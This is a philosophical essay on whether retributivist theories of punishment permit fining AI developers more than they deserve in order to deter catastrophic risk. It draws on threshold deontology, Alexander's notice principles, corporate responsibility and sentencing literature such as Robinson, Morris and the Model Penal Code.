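A retributivist who accepts moral luck may object to the starting point and say that a developer whose model causes the catastrophe deserves far more punishment than one whose model doesn't. She can still think that the lucky developer did something seriously wrong. The philosopher R.A. Duff distinguishes attacks, which aim at harm, from endangerment, which exposes people to a risk of it. Unlike a failed attacker, a reckless driver who hurts nobody hasn't failed at what he was trying to do, but he has still wronged the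 people he put in danger. Endangerment fits AI developers better, since presumably none of them is aiming at a catastrophe. But the distinction also gives a reason to punish them less than attackers. Someone who knowingly imposes a risk of eight deaths on average may be very callous, but he doesn't seem as bad as someone who sets out to murder eight people.

Even if we accept all of this, it supports a different fine from the one in the example. The developer imposed about $100 million of expected harm by releasing the model, whether or not an incident followed. If the developer deserves a fine equal to that expected harm, the state should fine every such release $100 million. A $500 million fine after an incident comes to the same amount on average, but one developer in five pays five times what it deserves, and the other four pay nothing for doing the same thing. That is hard to accept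 for anyone who began by saying that luck shouldn't matter.

She could reply that desert isn't measured in dollars, and that a company willing to risk 77,000 lives for $50 million deserves much more than having to pay for the expected harm. I think that is plausible, but how much more is hard to say, for the same reason that it is hard to say whether an armed robber deserves two years in prison or three. And if the company does deserve to pay $500 million, the four companies that were lucky deserve to pay it too.

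### A developer that did not know

This argument is about risks the developer knew about. *Crime and Culpability* argues that a person who isn't aware of a risk isn't culpable for imposing it, however obvious it would have been to someone else. The book discusses parents who are distracted by dinner guests and forget their child in the bath. They may be careless people, but they aren't thinking of the danger at the moment that matters, so they aren't choosing to ignore it. If the same is true of the developer, it deserves no punishment, and the whole $500 million is an upward departure.

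Duff disagrees about some of these cases. In his earlier work on recklessness, he argued that failing to notice something can itself show that one doesn't care about it, as when a bridegroom forgets his wedding because he is drinking with his friends. On this view, a developer might deserve punishment because nobody there thought to ask whether the model could cause a disaster. It would not deserve punishment if its staff looked hard and nobody could have found the danger at the time.

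Another way to blame an ignorant developer is to blame it for an earlier decision not to find out about the danger. Holly Smith's 1983 article *Culpable Ignorance* describes a doctor who blinds a premature baby by giving it too much oxygen, unaware of the danger because he hasn't read a recent issue of a medical journal. He is trying to help the baby, so any blame has to come from his earlier decision not to read the journal. Likewise, a developer that cancels its safety tests may know that it is leaving some dangers undiscovered, without knowing what they are. But it is unclear how harsh a sanction it deserves for that, because the decision to cancel looks the same whether the tests would have found a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe or nothing at all.

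It would be odd for a leading AI company to claim complete ignorance. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Ferzan has argued that a person can be reckless if he realizes what he is doing is dangerous, even if he doesn't have the particular danger in mind. That might cover a company whose executives think AI in general could kill everyone but have no specific worry about the model they are releasing. Still, almost everyone who runs a large business knows that something could go terribly wrong. If such general knowledge were enough, the difference between knowing and not knowing would mostly disappear.

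So the argument from risk is strongest when the developer had the estimate. It also gives companies a reason not to produce estimates, unless the law punishes them for failing to assess the risk.

### Moore's threshold

A retributivist could instead concede that the fine is undeserved and appeal to threshold deontology, the view that moral prohibitions bind us until the harm from respecting them becomes large enough. Michael Moore, one of the most prominent retributivists, calls himself a threshold deontologist. As Alexander (2000) describes his position in *Deontology at the Threshold*, we may not kill or torture an innocent person to save two or three others, even if that would have better consequences. But if enough lives are at stake, killing or torturing becomes permissible, and perhaps required. Moore's examples, which Cahill (2007) quotes in *Retributive Justice in the Real World*,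 include a nuclear war and a terrorist's nuclear bomb in a sizable city.

The argument, applied to the developer, has four steps. Punishing someone more than they deserve is wrong, even when it does somewhat more good than harm. Preventing a large enough disaster can outweigh that wrong. An AI catastrophe that killed tens of thousands of people would be large enough. The harsher fine would prevent such a catastrophe.

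The last step is the least secure. In Moore's cases, the terrorist is in custody before the bomb goes off, so torturing him might stop that explosion. A court fines our developer after the incident is over, so the fine can prevent a catastrophe only by making this company and others take future fines more seriously. Even without the fine, the chance of a catastrophe from the model was only 1 in 10,000.

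It is unclear how a threshold should apply to a small chance of an enormous harm. Suppose the threshold for an undeserved punishment of a certain size is 1,000 lives. The example has 77,000 lives at stake but fewer than eight expected deaths. If the threshold applies to the size of the possible disaster, it would almost always be met, because nearly any activity has some tiny chance of contributing to a huge disaster. If it applies to expected deaths, one release falls far short, but 130 similar releases together would reach 1,000. It would then be wrong to overpunish each developer considered separately, but permissible to adopt a policy of overpunishing all of them. Cahill notes that Alexander also raised the problem of uncertain and distant harms. The problem seems to me more serious for AI than for bombs.

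### Is any threshold arbitrary?

Alexander's main objection is that nothing in deontology explains why the threshold should be in one place and not another. Suppose it is at 1,000 lives, so that 999 expected deaths can't justify torturing the terrorist but one more would. Alexander points out that the authorities could then gain permission to torture by sending one more person into the building, or lose it by getting one person out.

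Moore replies with an analogy he credits to Joseph Raz. Water spills over a dam only when it reaches the top, but all the water below has helped to raise it there. So consequences always count, but they are enough to justify the act only past the threshold. Cahill and Alexander don't think this helps. When a 100-foot dam overflows by an inch, we only have to deal with the inch. If the analogy held and we could kill one person to save 100, then we could kill two to save 101, since each extra life saved past the threshold would justify another death. Alexander thinks the threshold would have to be a ratio, so that killing two requires saving 200.

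Moore also compares the threshold to a heap of stones: heaps exist, even though nobody can say exactly how many stones make one. Cahill answers that nothing important depends on whether we call some stones a heap, whereas the threshold determines whether torturing someone is right or wrong. I don't find this answer completely convincing, because a great deal depends on when a child becomes an adult, and nobody can say exactly when that happens either. The law sets a somewhat arbitrary age, and we don't conclude that children and adults are no different.

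*The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), a later reply in Heidi Hurd's collection on Alexander's work, argues that the more stringent obligation wins on both sides of the threshold. The duty not to torture is more stringent than the duty to save two lives, but less stringent than the duty to save a city. Morality therefore doesn't suddenly switch from one kind to another at the threshold. But this account still needs an independent way to measure stringency, or it just repeats that whichever duty wins is the one that should win.

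### Ryberg's dilemma

Ryberg (2021), in *Retributivism and the Proportionality Dilemma*, asks what thresholds would mean for punishment. He first considers a retributivist who allows no exceptions. Suppose a murderer deserves 20 years in prison, and keeping him for one extra day is the only way to prevent a terrorist attack that would kill thousands. This retributivist has to release him on time. She also has to insist on a $600 fine for a thief who deserves it, even if fining him $590 would prevent the attack.

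Few people will accept this, and Ryberg thinks retributivists are badly placed to ignore how absurd it seems. They have long argued against utilitarianism with the story of a sheriff who frames an innocent man to prevent racial violence. If a counterintuitive result is enough to refute utilitarianism, it should also refute an absolute ban on disproportionate punishment.

So suppose she allows exceptions. Theories of desert explain why offenders deserve punishment, but not when we may give them a different amount. Ryberg can't see where a threshold for exceptions would come from except our intuitions, and a threshold that is the same for every violation doesn't match them. It should take much more to justify imprisoning an innocent person for 20 years than to justify keeping a murderer for an extra day. But if the threshold is high enough for the innocent person, it is too high for the murderer's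 extra day, and the absolutist's problem returns.

The alternative is a sliding threshold, which rises with the amount of undeserved punishment. If the developer deserves a fine of $20 million, a fine of $21 million would need only a weak reason, and a fine of $500 million a very strong one. This seems right to me, but it requires knowing how strong a reason each amount of excess punishment needs, and Ryberg doubts that anyone has intuitions precise enough to determine this. Would preventing 43 burglaries justify overpunishing a burglar if preventing 42 would not? The judge would also have to compare different kinds of harm, such as 100 burglaries, 20 rapes and five murders. If each judge follows his own intuitions, two offenders who did the same thing may get very different punishments. Replacing the line with a gray area doesn't help, because we would then need to know where the gray area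 begins and ends.

Ryberg admits that none of this is conclusive. A retributivist could say that every moral theory has some strange implications, and that hers has fewer than the others. But then she has to show that her theory does better overall, and can no longer dismiss utilitarianism just by telling the story of the sheriff.

A threshold for AI developers would be hard to set for all of these reasons, and also because nobody knows the probabilities. But part of the difficulty is only in setting it precisely. Someone who can't tell whether 42 burglaries are enough may still be confident that an extra day in prison matters less than thousands of lives. Fining a $200 billion company a quarter of one percent of its value is probably closer to adding that extra day than to imprisoning an innocent man for 20 years.

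### Cahill's three models

Cahill considers thresholds from the perspective of police and prosecutors, who never have enough money to punish everyone. He compares three versions of retributivism by what each would require of them.

The absolutist model requires the state to give every offender it has identified all the punishment he deserves. A prosecutor could not give one offender immunity in exchange for evidence against ten worse ones, and a policeman could not let a shoplifter go in order to chase a murderer. Cahill calls this a practical fiasco. The threshold model lets officials make an exception when the consequences of doing their duty would be bad enough, and Cahill adds that the duty is presumably weaker for trivial offenses. He considers this model a conceptual muddle, because the duty suddenly stops binding officials once the threshold is crossed, and because the model doesn't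 specify where the threshold lies in their routine cases. He prefers what he calls consequentialist retributivism, which holds that deserved punishment is valuable and that officials should bring about as much of it as they can, so the prosecutor may let one offender off to convict the other ten.

This is a sensible approach for a prosecutor's office, but it does little to justify the $500 million fine. Cahill wants to maximize deserved punishment and says that undeserved punishment reduces the total. Overpunishing one developer could therefore be right if it somehow allowed the state to give several others what they deserve, but any lives it saved would not count toward the total. His model is more useful for justifying punishment that is lighter than deserved. If an engineer helped hide a dangerous test result, a prosecutor could spare her to get evidence against the executives who ordered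 the concealment.

### Thresholds when the state punishes

A private person who refuses to torture a terrorist can say that the terrorist, not he, will be responsible for the deaths that follow. In *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?*, Sunstein and Vermeule (2005) argue that the state can't use this excuse. They start from studies that seemed to show that executions deter murder, including one that estimated eighteen murders prevented per execution. If these studies are right, they argue, a state that refuses to execute murderers is choosing a policy under which many more innocent people will die. A governor who did nothing about domestic violence could not excuse himself by saying that he merely failed to act. Deontologists usually accept that bad enough consequences can override a prohibition on killing. Saving eighteen lives for one might well be enough, and capital punishment would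 then be obligatory.

The evidence for the figure of eighteen lives has not held up well. Critics attacked the studies as soon as they appeared, and in 2012 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that the research was not informative about whether the death penalty affects murder rates. But Sunstein and Vermeule asked their readers to set such doubts aside, and the moral argument doesn't depend on whether the doubts are correct.

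Steiker, in *No, capital punishment is not morally required*, accepts that governments have special responsibilities but denies that failing to deter a murder is equivalent to an execution. The state intends to kill the murderer, but it doesn't intend the murders it fails to prevent. An execution is also a punishment, and a punishment can be unjust in ways that other killings are not, for example if it is disproportionate to the crime. She thinks that Sunstein and Vermeule's reasoning would also commit us to torturing criminals or hurting their innocent relatives, if that deterred enough crime, and to executing drunk drivers, who cause many deaths but are much less culpable than murderers. *Killing in Good Conscience* similarly objects that the argument would justify other injustices by the state.

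The drunk driver example is the closest to AI. A developer might be no more culpable than a drunk driver but endanger far more people, so an argument based only on the number of lives at stake would support terrible punishments for its executives. Anyone who uses thresholds to justify harsher sanctions for AI developers has to explain why they would stop at fines.

I think Sunstein and Vermeule are mostly right on the narrower point about responsibility. Lee also argues, in *Deontology, Political Morality, and the State*, that a government can't escape responsibility for deaths its policies allow by saying it didn't intend or cause them. This makes it harder for the state to excuse tolerating a dangerous AI industry, but it doesn't follow that overpunishing is the right remedy. The state could require the precaution, inspect the laboratory or tax the risk, and none of these expresses undeserved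 blame. Similarly, a state that abolishes the death penalty can still try to prevent murder in other ways, so the eighteen lives count in favor of executions only if there is no better way to save them.

Someone who tortures a terrorist to save a city can treat the act as a terrible exception, but a statute that fines AI companies more than they deserve applies year after year, including in many cases where no catastrophe would have happened. If the threshold is supposed to preserve the ordinary force of desert, a permanent exception for a whole industry needs a better justification than a single act in an emergency.

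On the other hand, the state would be taking money from a company, and on a sliding threshold that should be much easier to justify than an execution.

### The satellite and the moat

In *The Doomsday Machine*, Alexander argues more radically that retribution and prevention are separate enterprises, and that the rule against punishing people more than they deserve applies only to retribution.

He begins with the hanging of pickpockets in Victorian England, though it doesn't matter to him whether this actually happened. Most people he asked thought it excessive, even if it deterred theft. He then imagines a satellite that can detect every crime and read the criminal's mind. It immediately disintegrates anyone who knows he is committing a crime and has no excuse or justification, whether the crime is murder or deliberately parking too long. Everyone knows about the satellite, and nobody can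 stop it once it has detected a crime.

This also sounds excessive, so Alexander compares it with more familiar precautions. A man who plans to break into a castle but can't swim writes to the owner, warning that his death will be the owner's fault unless the owner drains the moat. A burglar with a weak heart asks a homeowner to leave the valuables in plain sight, since searching for them might kill him. Most people think the owners may ignore these requests. If the intruders die, they haven't been punished excessively, and perhaps haven't been punished at all. Like the satellite's victims, they knew about the danger, had no right to do what they did, and went ahead.

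Alexander finds that most of the differences between the moat and the gallows don't matter. Pickpockets often escape, but the people he asked didn't think the satellite's fairness would change if it caught only one criminal in three. The moat kills before the theft and the hangman afterward, but Alexander could replace the moat with snakes whose venom takes a year to work. A moat may stop the theft, whereas hanging a pickpocket doesn't undo it. But Alexander thinks an owner may also put a bomb inside a diamond if he posts a notice about it, even though the bomb would destroy the diamond along with the thief.

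He concludes that prevention has two principles of its own. The wrongful-act principle requires that the person had no right to do what triggers the harm. The notice principle requires adequate warning. If both are met, the harm may exceed what the person deserves and even what prevention requires.

### The courthouse lawn

Alexander himself draws out the consequences of his view with an example. Five hundred sunbathers are trespassing on the lawn of a small-town courthouse. Carrying them off one by one would exhaust the sheriff, and hiring deputies would be expensive. On Alexander's view, the sheriff may instead put a machine gun on the roof, tell the sunbathers that it will start firing across the lawn in five minutes, and leave. If that is permissible, Alexander says, the sheriff can conceivably operate the gun himself, and the town council can make trespassing on the lawn punishable by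 machine-gunning.

Many readers will take this as a refutation. If two principles permit the sheriff to massacre sunbathers who think he is bluffing, there must be at least one more principle.

Alexander's deeper argument is about autonomy. Competent adults may gamble away things they deserve, such as their wages. The law may make wrongdoing a bad gamble, provided the gamble is fair, and the two principles ensure that it is. Someone who commits a crime knowing the odds and loses has no more grounds for complaint than a gambler who loses his wages. If a gambler could never end up with less than he deserved, he shouldn't be able to keep his winnings either.

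The philosopher Alan Goldman had already objected that a warning doesn't make an unjust act just. If I warn you that I will assault you whenever you say something I think is false, the warning doesn't entitle me to do it. Alexander replies that this example violates the wrongful-act principle, since you have a right to speak. That answers the assault example, but Goldman also mentioned a society that warns thieves it will cut off their hands, and thieves have no right to steal. Alexander dismisses this second example as a mere assertion that proportion matters. He is right, but the case for ignoring proportion also rests on intuitions, in its case about moats and diamonds, and most of us also have the intuition that cutting off a thief's hands is wrong.

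Alexander finds punishment by people harder to defend. The owner of the moat comes home and finds crocodiles attacking a trespasser who had been warned. The owner has a whistle that would call them off. If he must blow it, a judge who can choose a milder sentence seems obliged to choose it. Alexander says he isn't prepared to settle this, and that if the objection is sound, it is a reason to leave punishment to machines.

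Warren Quinn tried to close this gap in *The Right to Threaten and the Right to Punish* (1985). He also imagined devices that punish automatically, and argued that the right to set up a genuine threat comes before the right to punish. He thought that if we may protect ourselves by creating such a threat, we may also carry it out ourselves. I am not sure that this answers the man with the whistle. He could accept that he had the right to fill the moat with crocodiles and still deny that he may stand by while they eat someone.

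### Must prevention be proportionate?

Lawyers and philosophers who write about self-defense usually hold that defensive force must be necessary and proportionate. I may not kill an attacker if I could safely walk away, and I may not shoot a man to stop him from taking my sandwich, even if that is the only way to keep it.

English law once came close to Alexander's view. In *Ilott v Wilkes* (1820), a court denied compensation to a trespasser shot by a spring gun because he knew the wood contained them. In 1827, Parliament generally made it a crime to set spring guns. In a better-known Iowa case, *Katko v. Briney* (1971), Marvin Katko broke into an empty farmhouse to look for old bottles, and a shotgun trap badly injured his leg. He won $20,000 in compensation and $10,000 in punitive damages. The case is a worse test of Alexander's view because the owners had put up signs against trespassing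 but none about the gun, so Alexander could say that Katko had no proper notice.

Alexander objects that a proportionality requirement would rule out even minor harms in response to more minor wrongs, such as the spikes that damage your tires if you drive the wrong way out of a parking lot. But proportionality in self-defense allows a defender to do more harm than the attacker threatens. For example, a woman may kill a man to prevent him from raping her. The requirement rules out causing vastly more harm than the defender prevents, and ruined tires are not vastly worse than cars coming out of the wrong exit.

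Some philosophers base punishment itself on self-defense. But by the time we punish someone, his attack is over, so we seem to be hurting him to protect people from somebody else. Victor Tadros answers in *The Ends of Harm* (2011) that a wrongdoer who failed in his duty not to harm his victims now has a duty to protect them from other threats. Punishing him to deter others enforces that duty. The duty also limits the punishment, because he is required to suffer only so much to protect them.

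The $500 million fine is much easier to justify by this standard than the machine gun. The developer faces an expected loss of $100 million, and the fine is meant to prevent an expected harm of the same amount. A self-defense theorist could easily think that proportionate, since the developer is creating the danger. A $500 million fine meant only to prevent $20 million incidents would be much harder to defend.

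It is harder to show that the fine is necessary. A regulator that knows about the precaution can require it, which costs the developer $50 million but punishes no one undeservedly. The fine would be necessary only if the company knows which precautions are worth taking and the regulator doesn't, which may often be true for AI.

### Strict liability and an unsettled standard

Even without a proportionality requirement, Alexander's two principles would exclude many sanctions on AI developers. He limits his main argument to intentional violations of rights, and has doubts about punishing people under strict liability or for negligence. Someone who takes every reasonable precaution and still causes harm may have done nothing wrong. A person who doesn't realize he is being negligent doesn't know he is triggering the punishment, so he hasn't accepted any gamble. Alexander rejects the reply that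 everyone who acts knows he might be negligent by accident, because he thinks such general knowledge isn't enough.

A published rule that every developer must pay ten times the damage its models cause, however careful it was, might satisfy the notice principle, since developers would know at least roughly the odds of having to pay. But the rule would still violate the wrongful-act principle, because releasing a carefully tested model is not a wrong. Requiring developers to pay only for the damage is easier to justify, because compensation needn't be a punishment.

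Negligence fails for a different reason when the standard of care is unsettled. Suppose a developer tests its model the way most of the industry does, and a jury decides two years later that it should have run another kind of test. If the jury is right, the company did something wrong, but it could not have known where the jury would draw the line. Alexander himself wonders whether it is enough for an actor to know that he might face some punishment, or whether he must also know the amount and the chance of getting it. If a vague warning is enough, the notice principle permits almost anything, and if it isn't, courts would have to wait for clear standards before departing from desert.

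Legislatures could set those standards. A law might require a particular security measure before a developer releases a model above a certain size, and impose a heavy fine on any company that knowingly skips it. That would meet both principles, whatever one thinks of proportionality. It wouldn't address dangers the legislature hadn't foreseen, which may be the worst ones.

Alexander also worries about people who break the law because they sincerely believe they are doing right, such as conscientious objectors. They meet both of his principles, but he isn't sure that we may ignore their interests as we may ignore a burglar's. This worry is relevant to AI companies too. Anthropic has long defended building powerful AI as a bet that it is better to have safety-minded developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. An executive might break a safety rule because he thinks the world will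 be worse off if a rival gets there first. His motive would be quite unlike a burglar's, and he would also be hard to deter.

### Can a company deserve punishment?

When a company pays a fine, the money comes from its shareholders, and its employees may lose their jobs. Many of these people will have had nothing to do with the decision to skip the precaution. The shareholders may also include a charity. When OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, a nonprofit foundation ended up with about a quarter of the company, so a fine on OpenAI would fall partly on that foundation.

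Some philosophers think that the company itself can still deserve punishment. Peter French argued in 1979 that a corporation's decision-making procedures give it intentions that may differ from those of anyone who works there. Philip Pettit's *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007) argues that if we only blame individuals, people can organize themselves so that nobody is responsible. Sometimes an organization does something terrible although no individual in it is very much to blame. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank off Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open, 193 people died. The official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but the manslaughter prosecution collapsed because not enough of the fault could be attributed to any one senior person. Responsibility could easily be divided in this way at an AI company, with one team that knows about the 1 in 10,000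 estimate and another that decides on the release.

Manuel Velasquez replied to French that only people act. A corporation has no body or mind apart from those of its members, so when it does wrong, some of them did wrong, and punishing it hurts the others as well. French's supporters can point out that punishing a person also hurts the innocent. When a father goes to prison, his children suffer, and we don't say that the court has punished them. But the father suffers too, and it is much less clear that a fined company suffers anything beyond what its owners and workers suffer.

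Shareholders meet only one of Alexander's two conditions for a fair gamble. They had notice, since they bought their shares knowing that the company might have to pay fines, and they would have kept the profits if it had got away with skipping the precaution. But they haven't done anything wrong, because buying a share in an AI company is legal and usually innocent. Employees with no shares are in a worse position, since they gain less from the risk and can't spread their jobs across many companies.

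For a retributivist, much depends on whether a company can deserve punishment, as French argues and Velasquez denies. If it can, it can also be punished more than it deserves, and the $500 million fine needs one of the justifications above. If it can't, no fine on a company is a deserved punishment, not even one of $20 million. The fine is then closer to a tax on risky decisions, and desert's limit on punishment doesn't apply to it. Shareholders may still complain that the fine is unfair to them, but they could say much the same about a safety regulation that cost them $500 million.

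These arguments about fines on companies do not justify harsher prison sentences for executives. Executives are people and can certainly be punished more than they deserve, so a retributivist who stops worrying about fining companies too heavily has no reason to stop worrying about imprisoning executives for too long.

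## What conditions for departing have been proposed?

A retributivist who would let the state fine a developer more than it deserves has to explain when the state may do so. Threshold deontology provides only an outline of an answer, that preventing enough harm can outweigh a wrong. Writers on criminal sentencing have tried to be more specific because judges regularly face this conflict, for example when an offender deserves two years in prison but the judge thinks five would make the public safer. Most of the detailed conditions come from this literature, and most of them are about people rather than companies.

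### Robinson's hybrid principles

In 1987, the criminal-law scholar Paul Robinson complained that lawyers learn a list of purposes for punishment but not what to do when the purposes conflict. The usual purposes are giving offenders what they deserve, deterrence, rehabilitation and incapacitation, which means making an offender unable to commit more crimes, usually by imprisonment. Robinson imagines a young addict who sells drugs to pay for his habit and a young bank teller who steals from her cash drawer. Treatment might be the best way to keep the addict out of trouble, but a judge could give him a long prison term to deter other dealers. The same judge could put the teller on probation because nobody will trust her with cash again, so she is no longer dangerous. Each sentence serves a recognized purpose, so the judge could justify both even if the real reason for the difference was that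 the judge liked the teller more.

Robinson warns that without a ranking of the purposes of punishment, a judge can pick whichever one justifies the sentence she already wants. Legislators also switch between purposes. Most American states keep an insanity defense because the insane aren't to blame, though abolishing it might keep more dangerous people locked up. The same states use strict liability to deter, though it can punish people who aren't to blame. Von Hirsch found a similar gap in Swedish law, which required judges to maintain obedience to the law and foster rehabilitation but didn't specify how to weigh prediction against desert. In an AI case, a judge could cite deterrence to justify a harsher penalty for a company she dislikes, or justify a lighter one for a company she admires by saying it has already fixed the fault.

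*Hybrid Distributive Principles* (Robinson 2008) sets out several ways to resolve conflicts between desert and other purposes, such as deterrence. Suppose a developer deserves a $20 million fine, but deterrence requires $500 million. The law could always impose the larger sanction, or always give one purpose priority. It could set the amount by deterrence and use desert only as a limit. It could combine the two, for example by taking the average, $260 million. Or it could set the amount by desert and choose the method to serve other purposes, so that the developer loses $20 million but has to spend it on supervised safety work.

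In 1987, Robinson ranked desert first. As other writers usually describe his scheme, crime control may override desert only when necessary to prevent an intolerable amount of crime. This condition is demanding and, like Moore's threshold, hard to apply to a small chance of a catastrophe.

Robinson (2008) revised the scheme in *A Practical Theory of Justice*. He starts from "empirical desert", which is what ordinary people think an offender deserves, as researchers learn by asking them. He then considers deviations that are inconspicuous, deviations that control crime more effectively, and deviations that serve another interest. He again treats the method of punishment as a separate question.

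Robinson thinks that people obey the criminal law partly because they believe it is just. *A Truce in Criminal Law's Distributive Principle Wars?* cites research finding that a system that conflicts with the community's idea of justice provokes resistance and subversion. A sentence harsher than the community considers just may therefore deter some crimes and encourage others. On this reasoning, punishment should depart from what is deserved to control crime only if doing so prevents more crime than the law's loss of moral credibility causes.

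This has odd implications for AI developers. If nobody notices a departure, the law loses no credibility, so a quiet increase in a fine would be easier to justify than an announced one. And if the public thinks AI companies deserve enormous fines, an enormous fine isn't a departure. A philosopher who believes in desert will object that the public might be wrong about what a company deserves, particularly just after a frightening incident.

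Robinson (2003) also argues, in *The A.L.I.'s Proposed Distributive Principle of 'Limiting Retributivism'*, that if we can't tell from the data which distribution of punishment would prevent the most crime, the law should at least do justice. Anyone who wants a departure therefore has to supply the evidence, and there will rarely be much for a catastrophe that has never happened.

### Morris and the Model Penal Code

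Norval Morris, who named limiting retributivism, called any sentence within the range set by desert "not undeserved". Frase (2003), in *Limiting Retributivism*, calls Morris's theory the consensus model of punishment and finds some version of it in almost every American state.

In 1985, Morris and Marc Miller also proposed conditions for relying on predictions. They accepted that a judge may give a dangerous offender a longer sentence, but never longer than the offender could deserve without the prediction. They also required reliable evidence that the offender is substantially more likely to be violent than someone with a similar record who committed a similar crime. For AI, that would mean comparing the developer with similar developers instead of asking whether AI is dangerous in general.

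The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, approved new sentencing provisions for its Model Penal Code in 2017. Reitz and Klingele, who led the drafting, describe the policy in *Model Penal Code* (2019) as utilitarianism within limits of proportionality. They avoided Morris's label because many people now associate retribution with vengeance.

Under the provisions, a sentence must fall "within a range of severity proportionate to the gravity of offenses", the harm to victims and the offender's blameworthiness. Within that range, judges may pursue rehabilitation, deterrence, incapacitation and a few other goals "when reasonably feasible". The sentence must be no more severe than these purposes require. An appeals court may reduce any disproportionately severe sentence, even one the legislature made mandatory, and it must use its own judgment instead of deferring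 to the trial judge.

So neither Morris nor the Code gives a condition under which a punishment may exceed the deserved range. Suppose the developer deserves a fine between $10 million and $40 million for the $20 million incident. The danger of a catastrophe could justify a fine of $40 million, but no more. Since the incident has a 1 in 5 chance of happening, the expected fine would be at most $8 million, which is far too little to make the company buy a $50 million precaution.

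The range may also be narrower than Morris hoped. Robinson points out that sentences must still rank offenders by blame, and that a liberal democracy should be willing to use only a limited range of punishments. If the longest acceptable prison term were twenty years and judges could distinguish forty degrees of blame, each degree would get about six months, leaving little room to adjust sentences for deterrence. This objection is weaker for corporate fines, because there are many more usable fines between $1 and $10 billion than usable prison terms between one day and twenty years. But a developer still shouldn't pay more than one that is clearly more blameworthy.

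Reasonable feasibility is a different kind of condition, which requires a realistic basis for believing that the sanction will achieve its aim. The drafters require more than a judge's hunch but less than scientific proof. Reitz and Klingele think that even this modest test would change American sentencing a great deal, because criminologists have found so little evidence that more severe penalties deter.

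For this reason, judges under the Code may not send someone to prison, or keep him there longer, to deter other people. Judge Patricia Wald called general deterrence at sentencing "a big weapon without a target mechanism", because a judge has no reliable way to know whether a harsher sentence will prevent crimes elsewhere, or how much harsher it would need to be.

The ban caused one of the longest debates of the project. Many experienced judges on the Institute's council wanted to keep the power to use sentences in white-collar cases to deter others, because they thought white-collar offenders do weigh risks and benefits. The drafters kept the ban for individual sentences, but legislatures and sentencing commissions can still consider deterrence when they set penalties. If good evidence appeared that prison deters white-collar offenders, a commission could write guidelines based on it.

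The ban is about prison, but the reasoning extends to fines on AI developers. A legislature could announce a heavy fine for skipping a particular test, and every developer would know about it before deciding whether to run the test. By contrast, a judge who quintuples a fine after an incident is guessing how much other companies will notice and change.

### The "vivid danger" test

Another set of conditions comes from a British debate about how long to detain dangerous offenders. In 1981, a working party led by Jean Floud proposed special protective sentences. An offender could get one only if he threatened grave harm, was at fault, had caused or risked grave harm before, and could not be dealt with in a less restrictive way.

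Bottoms and Brownsword (1982), in *Dangerousness Debate After the Floud Report*, thought these conditions would wrongly rule out quarantine. A person with a deadly infectious disease can threaten everyone around her without being at fault. If the state may still quarantine her, fault can't be a general condition for restricting someone to protect others.

Bottoms and Brownsword started from Ronald Dworkin's theory of rights, which holds that the state must treat everyone with equal concern and respect, and that only a competing right can defeat an individual's right. An offender kept in prison after his deserved sentence ends certainly loses his freedom, whereas somebody else might lose her safety if he is released. They thought that the certain loss normally outweighs the possible one.

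One proposed condition for departing from what is deserved is that the danger is vivid. The Centre for Crime and Justice Studies' *Editorial Comment* traces the concept of vivid danger to 1983 and lists its elements as seriousness, frequency and immediacy, qualified by certainty. Seriousness is how bad the injury would be. Frequency is how many such acts to expect over a period, and immediacy is how soon to expect the next one. Certainty is how sure we can be that the person will do it.

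A man who has twice tried to kill his former wife, and who promises to try again on the day he gets out, probably meets the test. A burglar who will almost certainly burgle again does not, because burglary isn't serious enough. A man with a 1 in 50 chance of killing someone in the next ten years also fails it, because the harm he threatens, though serious enough, is neither imminent nor likely.

Andrew Ashworth and von Hirsch, who defend proportionate sentences more strictly than most, took the proposal seriously. They could accept it for extraordinary dangers, but only as an exception to what justice ordinarily requires, and they doubted that a legal system could easily keep that exception narrow. British experience supports this doubt, since the offenses that could trigger indeterminate detention ranged from murder to voyeurism, according to a paper from the Centre for Crime and Justice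 Studies.

In ordinary cases, Ashworth allows much smaller departures. According to Thorburn, in *Proportionate Sentencing and the Rule of Law*, Ashworth would have the judge first work out the exact proportionate sentence. She could then depart from it by up to 15 percent for reasons other than desert, which she must state clearly to the offender and the public. Under this cap, a deserved fine of $20 million could rise only to $23 million, which is much too small an increase to deter the developer. The duty to give reasons also conflicts with Robinson's reason for tolerating inconspicuous deviations, since a judge who explains a departure makes it conspicuous.

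### From dangerous people to dangerous companies

The vivid danger test is about detention, which prevents crime mainly by keeping the offender away from his victims. A fine leaves the developer free to release another model, and helps only if it changes what this company or another one decides to do. So when the sanction is a fine, the test must also require the state to be sure enough that the fine would reduce the danger, which is close to the Code's requirement of reasonable feasibility.

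Immediate danger is a good reason to issue an emergency order but a poor reason to impose a heavier penalty. If a model is likely to cause a catastrophe next week, the state should stop the company from running it. A larger fine would take months or years to impose, and the catastrophe may leave nobody to collect it. Fines do more good when the danger is some way off, because companies then have time to respond.

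Frequency matters less too. A violent man may attack many people over ten years, but one AI catastrophe could be the only one.

The element of certainty would do the most to block departures. If a danger has to be more likely than not, no 1 in 10,000 risk will qualify, however many people it threatens. Certainty can refer to how likely the harm is or to how strong the proof of that likelihood is, and the law has to set a standard for each. A court could have overwhelming evidence that the chance is 1 percent, or weak evidence that it is 90 percent. Vars (2012) asks whether a 1 percent chance of a future crime could count as clear and convincing evidence that a sex offender is dangerous. He thinks the Constitution requires courts to consider likelihood and strength of proof together. By his calculation, only one of the twenty jurisdictions that detained sex offenders as dangerous required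 anything close to the minimum likelihood.

For a company, a legislature could reasonably allow a departure based on a low likelihood of catastrophe, such as a 1 in 10,000 chance of a trillion-dollar loss, but only if the prosecutor proved that estimate by clear and convincing evidence. This would be a terrible rule for imprisoning people but a much less terrible one for fining them, because a mistaken fine takes money rather than years of someone's life.

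In *Risks, Rights, Statistics and Compulsory Measures*, Meyerson (2009) imagines 400 violent offenders, three-quarters of whom will offend again. If the state detains all of them, it detains 100 harmless people, known as false positives. She argues that the community should bear most of the risk of such errors, because freedom from mistaken detention is too important to trade against public safety. The share of false positives would be much larger if the state fined 10,000 AI developers more than they deserved because each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. On average, 9,999 of them would never have caused one.

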